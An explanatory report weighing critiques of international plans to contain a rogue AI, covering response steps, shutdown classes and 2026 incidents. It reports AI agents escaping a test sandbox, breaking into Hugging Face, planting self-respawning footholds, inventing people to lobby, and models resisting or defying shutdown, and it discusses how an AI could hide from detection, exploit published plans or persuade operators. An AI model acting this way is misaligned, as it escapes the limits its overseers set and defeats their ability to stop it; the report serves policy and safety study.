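# Critiques of international plans to contain a rogue AI, and the replies

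## What an international containment playbook is and how it is meant to work

An international containment playbook is a written plan for stopping an AI system that has escaped human control. Governments agree on it before a crisis, and it specifies who raises the alarm, who confirms it, who may order a shutdown, which networks and data centers go offline, and who decides when they can come back online. Most of the writing on such plans dates from 2025 and 2026. Earlier AI safety research dealt almost entirely with preventing an escape and offered little guidance on responding to one.

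Critics argue that such a plan would come too late, that a capable AI would evade it, that states would abandon it once it required sacrifices, that carrying it out would be ruinous, and that having it would weaken prevention. Nearly every objection concerns a particular step of the plan, so this report describes the steps first.

### The terms

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its developers' and users' control and works against attempts to stop it by hiding, copying itself or fighting back. This resistance distinguishes it from ordinary software, which often gets out of control.

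Loss of control is the wider situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This wording comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by scientists from many countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts it because it excludes everything short of catastrophe. Other definitions are much broader. In a comparison of definitions, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote a US Senate bill that counts any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

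An incident from July 2026 shows how much these definitions differ. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on the 19th. The computer scientist Stuart Russell counts this as a significant loss of control. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI called it a warning of a path to losing control, which is a weaker claim. The incident plainly qualifies under the Senate wording but probably not under the International AI Safety Report's, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly by that report's standard.

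A plan that starts automatically needs a definition that people can apply under pressure. The wide definition triggers the plan whenever a chatbot misbehaves, while the narrow one may trigger it only when control is already nearly lost. Stix and colleagues worry about the first mistake, which they call "crying wolf".

Containment means stopping the AI from spreading and acting, without necessarily destroying it. Neutralization means removing the AI so that it does not return when containment ends. Pre-authorization is consent that a government gives before a crisis, so that a measure can start once a stated condition, the trigger, is met. In an international plan, the most important consent is that of the host state, the country where the data centers or networks are located.

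### The chain of steps

Gruetzemacher finds much the same sequence in all the recent proposals: detection, verification, containment, neutralization, and recovery. It closely follows the routine of ordinary computer-security teams. He includes authorization in the response, where heavier measures need consent from higher up. An international plan has to make authorization a separate step, because the government that detects the AI may not be the one that can shut it down.

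Suppose a model in one country copies its weights (the file of numbers that defines it) to rented servers in two other countries.

Somebody has to notice that an AI is out of control, and today that is mostly the developer. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They also found that models may behave differently in a test than in use. Openly released models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run and modify them unobserved.

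The next step is verification, which means establishing whether the cause is an AI, a human intruder or a bug, and, if it is an AI, how many copies exist and where they are. These findings determine which measures fit. Gruetzemacher wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before the heaviest measures, but concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. His framework covers neither detection nor verification, a large gap that he lists among its limitations.

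The next step is authorization. If the three governments have agreed in advance to switch off commercial data centers when the trigger is met, they can act without negotiating. Otherwise, the first government has to call the other two and ask them to do it on its word.

Then operators carry out the containment measures. The time from the escape to this point is the response time:

response time = detection + verification + authorization + execution

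The plan works only if this sum is less than the time the AI needs to put itself out of reach. Pre-authorization shortens only the third term.

Neutralization is easy to forget, and Gruetzemacher is right to insist on it. If operators reconnect the networks while copies survive, they face the same threat again, from an AI that may have learned from its failed attempt. He imagines an AI that splits its weights among thousands of household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When headlines report that the emergency is ending, the program reassembles the model. The sure remedy is to keep some of the containment in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, and he doubts that anyone would do either except after a near-existential disaster.

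Recovery means restarting what the plan shut down. Machines first run in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. Recovery also includes repairing the damage caused by both the AI and the plan itself.

### Who proposes what

Each of the four main proposals covers part of this chain.

Somani and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND in July 2025, mostly identified gaps rather than setting out a plan. They found no agreement on which warning signs to watch for and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. International coordination is one of their dozen recommendations. They also recommend that governments agree on a shared definition and detection criteria, track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect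 whistleblowers, and that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues wrote for the research organisation Apollo Research, appeared in November 2025. It places twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic damage as a stand-in for both. From these it derives three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control causes maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

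Proponents of containment playbooks do not present them as an answer to every AI. A playbook is mainly useful for the middle degree of loss of control, because a Deviation does not call for one and a Strict loss of control leaves nobody able to carry it out. Gruetzemacher also sees no point in a response plan when regaining control is impossible. He recommends hardening infrastructure beforehand so that fewer situations reach that point.

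Despite its title, the Apollo report is mostly about prevention. It recommends that those who deploy an AI system consider where they use it and limit its tools, resources and permissions to what the task requires. It lists "wide-reaching" and "easy-to-enact" emergency response plans among the governance measures for a future in which AI systems could cause loss of control at any time.

The diplomatic part comes from Chatham House, the London policy institute. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that binding agreement on advanced AI is close to impossible now and may become possible only after a crisis. It therefore recommends that governments draft treaties now and hold them until then. Its model is the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases used in refrigeration.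 A full draft of that amendment was ready years before states adopted it. According to the paper, a pre-drafted AI treaty would need a fixed core of obligations, modules to match the particular crisis, and existing bodies to enforce it.

It would also contain "red lines", levels or types of risk that the parties agree in advance to treat as unacceptable. Crossing one would allow certain protocols to start, such as threat reporting, but would not trigger a joint shutdown. Automatic triggers belong to a separate recommendation on domestic emergency powers, which would let a government demand data from companies or impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the use of any prepared agreement would still depend on political will at the time. Their drafting phase leaves enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later, although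 pre-authorization requires settling these questions.

### The measures themselves

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 is the most concrete about what governments would switch off. He begins with what an AI needs to survive and act at global scale: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. He orders these roughly by how much collateral damage shutting them down would cause, from least to most. He then sorts the measures into three classes.

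| Class | Reach | Measures against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected system, other AI systems sent against it |
| 1 | Networks and data centers beyond that | Splitting or shutting down networks, closing computing clusters or whole cloud regions, disabling autonomous robots, coordinated international response |
| 2 | Power, production and other critical infrastructure | Widespread emergency shutdown, with catastrophic collateral damage accepted |

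Against a rogue AI, these measures are applied in escalating steps. Each step needs approval from a higher level than the last and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2, the top step, to affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies, and mentions that high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or nuclear weapons could cause the same conditions. For accidental loss of control, where nothing is resisting, he prefers circuit-breakers, which are automatic interruptions that are quick to reset.

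He says a government is justified in moving up to a class once the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that the measures in that class would do. He probably means expected damage, since he also reserves Class 2 for "imminent human disempowerment", and counting only damage already done would have everyone wait for a civilizational disaster before turning off the power. But somebody then has to estimate the expected damage within hours and defend that estimate to other governments.

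Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to require closing just two or three data centers. An AI that has spread beyond one is probably running in many, so the response would jump from Class 0 to Class 1 with no step in between. An international plan begins at that jump, when the measures no longer involve only one company.

How well the classes work depends on the opponent, and he distinguishes four types by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself. The mildest is a nuisance that resists shutdown but cannot do so for long. The second is a highly capable system that has only just escaped and still depends on computers that someone can identify, which gives responders a short window to act. The third is a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across clouds and household devices and are very hard to eradicate as a group. The worst is a capable, well-entrenched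 system that has prepared for the countermeasures. He labels only this last type "rogue AI" when he sorts the four, but elsewhere he uses the term for adversarial systems in general, and here it covers all four. Class 1 assumes that the AI runs on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and he warns that this may not hold against a sophisticated adversary.

The framework barely covers international action, though it lists "coordinated international response" in a table. Gruetzemacher calls this omission one of the most significant limitations of his work, and accepts that no single country could manage a major, widely spread incident "without cooperation or violations of other nations' sovereignty".

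The playbook that critics attack combines measures from Gruetzemacher, advance agreements from Chatham House and warning systems from RAND. It also includes the host state's prior consent, which none of these sources covers in detail.

### What exists

No pre-authorized international playbook was publicly known to be in force in early December 2026, though a classified or little-noticed one could exist. The known arrangements are national, voluntary, or still under discussion.

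China's written plans go furthest. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. September 2025 guidelines for generative AI providers sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, with protocols for each phase from prevention to reconstruction. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) judge that the country's AI rules so far aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, and only secondarily at catastrophe.

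Western rules mostly concern reporting. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Senate Bill 53 allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These rules help with detection, but they don't give a foreign government the right to have anything switched off.

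An episode in June 2026 came closer to an actual shutdown. A US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. One government can evidently take a commercial model offline worldwide when the developer complies and is still able to shut the model down, but the developer of a rogue AI has lost that ability.

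Senior officials have also practised responding to simulated AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty officials playing cabinet members. The exercises did not commit anyone to anything.

On 9 November, several governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a declaration in Paris under which developers are to provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester" accord on keeping AI under human control, which Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes as still only a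 proposal. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that its details remained open in mid-November.

### Where the objections strike

Six objections recur, and each has its place on the chain.

- Detection, verification and authorization together take so long that the AI has spread before anyone acts; this is aimed at the first three links.
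- An AI that expects the plan can stay below the trigger and leave copies behind, which undermines detection at one end and neutralization at the other.
- Cutting networks and releasing counter-software would not stop an AI that runs in many places at once, so containment and neutralization fail even when everyone acts in time.
- Host states will refuse to close their own data centers when the moment comes, whatever they signed, and the chain then breaks at authorization.
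- Shutting down networks and power could hurt more people than the AI would have, an objection to containment in Classes 1 and 2 and to any optimism about recovery.
- A plan that would not work still breeds false assurance, the belief that the danger is under control because a plan exists, and so weakens prevention; this one attacks no single link but the decision to build the chain at all.

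## Whether governments could act before the AI spreads

Whether the speed objection holds depends on how quickly governments respond and how quickly the AI copies itself. A small model shows how these combine.

### The race in numbers

Suppose N0 copies of an AI escape and their number doubles every d hours. After t hours there are

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

copies. Responders have to deal with however many exist when containment takes effect, so the t that matters is the response time.

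In a hypothetical example with invented round figures, ten copies of an AI escape and their number doubles every 6 hours. Detecting the escape takes 40 hours, verifying it 6, authorizing a response 24 and carrying it out 2. That adds up to 72 hours, or twelve doublings, by which time there are about 41,000 copies.

| Change to the example | Response time | Copies at containment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 hours | about 41,000 |
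| Authorization takes 1 hour | 49 hours | about 2,900 |
| Detection takes 4 hours | 36 hours | 640 |
| Both | 13 hours | about 45 |

Saving an hour at any step cuts the final number by about 11%, but more hours could be saved in detection. Authorization isn't the longest step, and even if every host state consented instantly, 48 of the 72 hours would remain.

Pre-authorization still helps, especially for governments that have already sped up detection. Once detection takes 4 hours, authorization is the longest remaining step, and shortening it reduces the number of copies from 640 to 45, which a few operators could plausibly track down. Shortening authorization also cuts the number by a factor of about 14 when detection is slower, but that leaves 2,900 copies, which would be much harder to track down.

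Turned around, the formula gives a deadline. If responders can cope with at most K copies, they have

t = d × log2(K / N0)

hours. For K = 1,000 that is just under 40 hours, and detection alone uses them up.

Average response times are misleading here. Suppose the response takes 36 hours half the time and 108 hours the other half. The average is still 72 hours, but the expected number of copies is now about 1.3 million, nearly all from the slow cases. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, likewise argues that an average response time should not hide occasional delays that run past a critical deadline. It also adds the easily overlooked step of confirming that the shutdown worked, without which nobody knows whether the AI is still spreading.

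The objection cannot be answered if d is short enough. Gruetzemacher accepts that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than humans make decisions, and that detection might then come too late for certain measures. So it matters how long real responses take and how fast real systems spread. The incidents of 2026 provide a lot of evidence about response times but rather little about the speed of spread.

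### The Hugging Face attack

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. They could fetch software packages only through an internal server running a program called Artifactory, and they escaped through that server.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started well before July. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the server, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board the agents had improvised, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

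A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Ending the intrusion took two more days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face's later timeline starts earlier, with the agents' escape from the test environment. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the first action in that timeline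 was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That is about 108 hours, as long as the slow case above.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model had carried it out. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service until 20 July, when it was following up a separate alert from the day before. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. From that match and an OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's records, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

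That discovery came twelve days after the agents returned to the internet. Waiting for authorization caused none of the delay, because OpenAI owned the machines and could have stopped the test at any time. There had also been an alert on 27 June, and if that counts as detection, verification took 23 days. Hugging Face had a similar but milder problem. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority.

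The 6 hours allowed for verification in the example look optimistic. Existing proposals also offer less help with verification than with any other step.

Part of the difficulty was that Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. It used AI agents for the analysis, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines. The attacking agents had also encoded their traffic, and noze notes that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A government verifying an escape would face the same obstacles. One remedy that costs almost nothing is to choose and test a model for forensic work before the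 crisis, as Hugging Face now advises.

Carrying out the shutdown also took longer than two hours. Cutting off the intruders at Hugging Face did not stop the agents at OpenAI, where some were still taking over more machines on 19 July. One group got back in with key material and code that earlier agents had left in the server's cache. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. The company reported that all workloads of that model family were shut down by 23 July, but it then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. The complete shutdown took nine days, even though OpenAI had no foreign government to consult and the AI was not trying to survive.

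Defenders of the playbook could fairly say that the company had no procedure for such an event, and that a written plan is meant to prevent this kind of confusion. The delays therefore support planning much more strongly than they support a treaty about consent.

Politicians turned first to the power to order a shutdown. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model when control is lost. But in July nobody had refused to shut anything down. The bill's other provisions, on reporting incidents and preserving forensic records, are more relevant to what went wrong. DW also points out that the order would still depend on the company's cooperation. It would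 help against a reluctant company but would do little about copies of the model that had left the company's machines.

### One hour in Britain, 84 days in Australia

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It gave seven models a hacking exercise and ran it 122 times, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to lobby for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

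On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

The activity began on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, since nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. Verification, authorization and execution then took one hour together, an excellent result that proponents can cite as proof that a prepared team is fast. The total response time was still roughly 72 hours, and pre-authorization could have shortened it by only a few minutes.

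The hour also depended on one body, AISI, running the test, receiving the alert, having the authority to act and controlling the machines. An international response divides these roles among a developer, a cloud company and at least two governments, and each handover takes time.

The Australian Medicare case gives an idea of how long it can take for a government to learn of an incident. The country's public health insurance scheme was reportedly accessed on 18 June, and the government received the report 84 days later, on 10 September. Consent given in advance doesn't help a government that doesn't yet know about the incident.

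The reporting deadlines in California, the EU and New York, which range from 24 to 72 hours, are shorter than that but still long compared with how fast the AI could spread. If copies double every 6 hours, they multiply by 16 in 24 hours and by about 4,000 in 72. The rules also can't help when a company fails to notice an incident, or misreads it, as OpenAI did in June.

In October three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches its limits without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agencies recommend notifying affected parties, preserving evidence and checking containment before work resumes. The article complains that countries still have no common record of such failures.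 One lab calls an event a safety anomaly and another calls much the same thing a cyber incident. An official verifying a foreign warning therefore has to work out what its terms mean before deciding whether a trigger has been met.

### How fast an AI could copy itself

None of these incidents was a self-sustaining escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computing power supplied by OpenAI, and stopped when OpenAI withdrew it. In AISI's tests, no agent tried to break out of its isolated environment. The Medicare case did not involve a self-sustaining system either. All three are therefore evidence of how quickly people respond, but d remains almost unknown.

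The best data on growth come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators whom OpenAI let into its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted the agents that used the main message board. One agent set it up on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

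The number of agents involved grew from one to 50 in a few hours, which is more than five doublings and much faster than in the example. Growth from 50 to 1,200 took days, even though it was fewer than five further doublings, so the growth wasn't exponential. The number rose steeply while there were agents nearby to recruit, then in steps as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. It fell on the 12th, when many runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish.

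These agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them, and some found each other. This is reassuring about self-replication, but less so about how fast a rogue AI could spread. Inside a company that already runs thousands of instances, a rogue AI may not need to copy anything if it can recruit the others, and recruiting a running agent takes one message. The formula above does not account for recruitment.

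AIs have also spread things other than copies of themselves. The attackers at Hugging Face built what noze calls a "self-respawning fleet" across eleven of Hugging Face's machines. The fleet was made up of footholds, small programs that came back when someone removed them, while the model directing them stayed where it was. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. A defender can mistake footholds for copies of the AI, or the reverse. This matters for verification because the AI keeps running after a defender removes a foothold, and another AI can use any footholds that remain after the first is shut down.

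To copy itself in the full sense, an AI has to obtain its own weights, find a machine that can run them and keep the new copy running. In AISI's tests of self-replication, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%, which makes the speed objection look urgent. But the figure dates from 2025, so it describes models older than the ones in the July incidents, and current models would probably do better. The tests also took place in controlled environments, where no cloud company was watching for stolen accounts and no defender was deleting copies. Nor does the success rate show how quickly the number of copies would double. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts might need ten minutes or a week for each, and whether governments could act in time depends on which.

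No public measurement of d exists, so any claim about whether an AI would spread before a government could act depends on a guess at d.

### What proponents reply

Proponents have three answers, and they hold under different conditions.

**Hardware limits how fast an AI can spread.** Each copy of a large model needs a server with specialised chips, and often several servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observes that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful systems run across many computers. That is true, but it also slows the AI down, because the AI has to find that many computers for every copy, and the owner of each one may notice.

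The model can include this. If the reachable hardware has room for at most K copies, growth follows an S-shaped curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

If there is room for only 5,000 copies and everything else in the example stays the same, the AI reaches about 4,460 copies after 72 hours instead of 41,000. Those copies fill almost 90% of the available space, so for responders' purposes the AI has already finished spreading. After 36 hours it has about 570 copies, only slightly fewer than the 640 it would have without any limit. A limit on hardware therefore restricts the size of the disaster but gives responders very little extra time early on, when it would help them most.

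The argument that available hardware limits the AI's spread holds best for a frontier model that must rent or steal scarce servers. Gruetzemacher's swarm of modest agents could run on household devices, so the limit would be too high to have any practical effect.

**A newly escaped AI is exposed for a while.** It has to do conspicuous things to spread beyond the few machines it starts on. The Hugging Face case strongly supports this. The agents scanned networks, overloaded a server and created administrator accounts, and the alert of 27 June and the first break-in were two weeks apart. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, on the one case it knew best, but the claim is plausible because the agents discussed their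 plans so openly.

However, the window is useful only if someone detects the AI during it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. An attack that the monitoring misses goes undetected until an outsider happens to notice the damage. The reply also assumes that the AI will start acting before it is ready to be noticed. If the AI hides until it has prepared, there may be no visible window at all.

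The proponents' strongest evidence concerns automatic measures, which don't require a meeting. Under the procedure OpenAI adopted after the attack, its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something. For the most severe alerts, the people on call then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and Axios quotes its longer-term goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

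Under the new rule, the run on 27 June would have stopped unless somebody showed that it was safe. It was allowed to continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. In the example, if the alert and decision take an hour and execution takes two, the ten copies grow to 14. That figure may be slightly too low, because the clock starts when the monitor flags the activity and the copying may have started earlier. Even so, no other measure discussed here does as much to improve governments' chances of acting before the AI spreads.

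Pausing works for OpenAI because a mistaken pause loses only some hours of research, and its public disclosure shows that it had already accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). The company is also pausing its own work, on machines it owns. Eurasia Review recommends that armed forces do the same where events move faster than people can act, by setting limits beforehand and enforcing them with mechanisms that the AI cannot rewrite. The commander who sets those limits has authority over the system, as OpenAI does over its own.

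Neither condition holds between states. A mistaken trigger would shut down a cloud provider that another country's hospitals rely on, and under the half-hour rule that suits a research lab, one false alert could do this before anyone had checked it. Host states will want to verify the alarm first, which brings back the step that took 23 days at OpenAI. Automatic circuit-breakers can solve part of this problem if each operator installs them on its own systems. But once copies are running in three jurisdictions, someone still has to convince two foreign governments that the alarm is real, and the evidence will be logs like those that took Hugging Face's specialists hours to decipher with the help of a capable AI.

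## Whether an AI that expects the plan could defeat it

Critics doubt that a plan written beforehand can cope with a rogue AI, because the AI would adapt to the response, whereas an accident ends when someone breaks the connections that keep it going. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a rogue AI would be trying to outlast the people shutting it down, and it might know in advance what they were going to do. In Gruetzemacher's worst case, it would already have prepared for their measures.

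An AI could become such an opponent just by pursuing its task. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, warns that AI systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that they may derive subgoals that turn them against people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Staying switched on is an obvious subgoal, because a system can't achieve its goal while it is off.

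### Hiding until it is too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, make the objection in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that reveals its intentions early gets shut down, so a smarter-than-human AI has a strong incentive to hide them until it is too late for anyone to respond. Its developer may not notice when it becomes capable of escaping, or even when it escapes. By the time anyone notices, it may be running on computers that people can't or won't turn off.

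If they are right, the detection term in the response time has no upper limit, and the speed of the later steps hardly matters.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to write a trigger for such an AI. According to a Politico article that Rep. Lieu's office reproduces, possible triggers include attempts by an AI to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown orders, at least 10 deaths, and at least $100 million in economic damage. Concealment would work as a trigger only if someone detected it, and the deaths and damage would come only after the AI had acted.

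A trigger therefore tends to catch the systems least able to avoid it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 AI systems go rogue. Ninety are clumsy and ten are skilled at concealment, and the trigger catches 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones.

| | Clumsy | Skilled | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rogue systems | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Caught | 72 | 1 | about 1% |
| Missed | 18 | 9 | 33% |

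Governments could point to 73 successes, but 72 of them would not show how the plan performs against a skilled opponent. Evidence from real systems calls for the same caution. Semafor wrote in July 2026 that developers had already caught models resisting shutdown in several ways, and nobody knows how many attempts they missed. Using AI systems as monitors may not solve this. Fortune (2026) describes a university test in which seven models defied orders that would have shut down another model.

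Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is hard to test, because a year without incidents fits it as well as a year full of them. But the argument is strongest if AI systems go abruptly from being unable to hide to being excellent at it. If the ability grows gradually, systems that hide poorly will try first and fail, which will give people a warning. The events of 2026 look more like gradual growth, since OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly.

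In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer this with a point more about companies than AI. They say that developers have already seen models planning to steal their own weights and explained each case away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. OpenAI's handling of the alert of 27 June fits this description uncomfortably well. But OpenAI then adopted a stricter rule on pausing, so companies do sometimes learn from warnings, though in this case it took a break-in at another company.

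Defenders also have an advantage over AI that they lack against human spies. Copies of one model are nearly identical, so a mistake by one copy exposes the rest. If each of 10,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a visible mistake, about ten will make one, and the chance that none does is below 1 in 20,000. This assumes that the copies make mistakes independently and that someone takes the first mistake seriously. The advantage suggests that a trigger should cover every copy of a model as soon as one copy misbehaves badly enough, even if the others seem harmless.

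### Publishing the plan or keeping it secret

A containment plan is useful only if many people know it. Host states have to know what they are consenting to, cloud operators have to know what to disconnect, and both have to practise. But an AI can read any plan that governments publish, and the plan will probably be in future models' training data, because developers train models on text from the internet.

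A secret plan can't coordinate several states if only a few officials know it, but if governments, cloud companies and emergency staff all share it, it probably won't stay secret from an AI that is good at breaking into networks. A secret plan also can't deter an AI, if deterrence works at all.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep only the key secret. Governments applying this principle to a containment plan would publish who decides and which measures they can use, but share the exact detection thresholds with only a few specialists. However, pre-authorization means agreeing in advance to act when a threshold is crossed. A government and its parliament will want to see that threshold before signing a plan that may require them to close their own country's data centers.

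Publishing the plan therefore weakens some steps more than others. A hand-operated switch at a power station works just as well if the AI knows about it. Publication weakens detection most, because detection often depends on the AI not knowing what will give it away.

### Persuading the people in charge of the switch

Even a working kill switch is useless if nobody is willing to use it. In September 2026 Hinton told CNN that kill switches would not work "in the long run". According to Business Today, he said a superintelligence would be "able to persuade the people in charge of the switch not to pull" it. *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that one senator's objection stopped an attempt to fast-track a kill-switch bill in the US Senate that same week.

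His claim is narrower than the headlines. He was talking about the long run, and by superintelligence he means AI that is "smarter than people", a definition he repeats in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, but he doesn't think people can rely on a switch forever. He would rather make AI systems care about people, which he told CNN (2026) might be possible "because we're still in control".

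The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June and since revised), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each group's change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral.

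| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They had chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best of them could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

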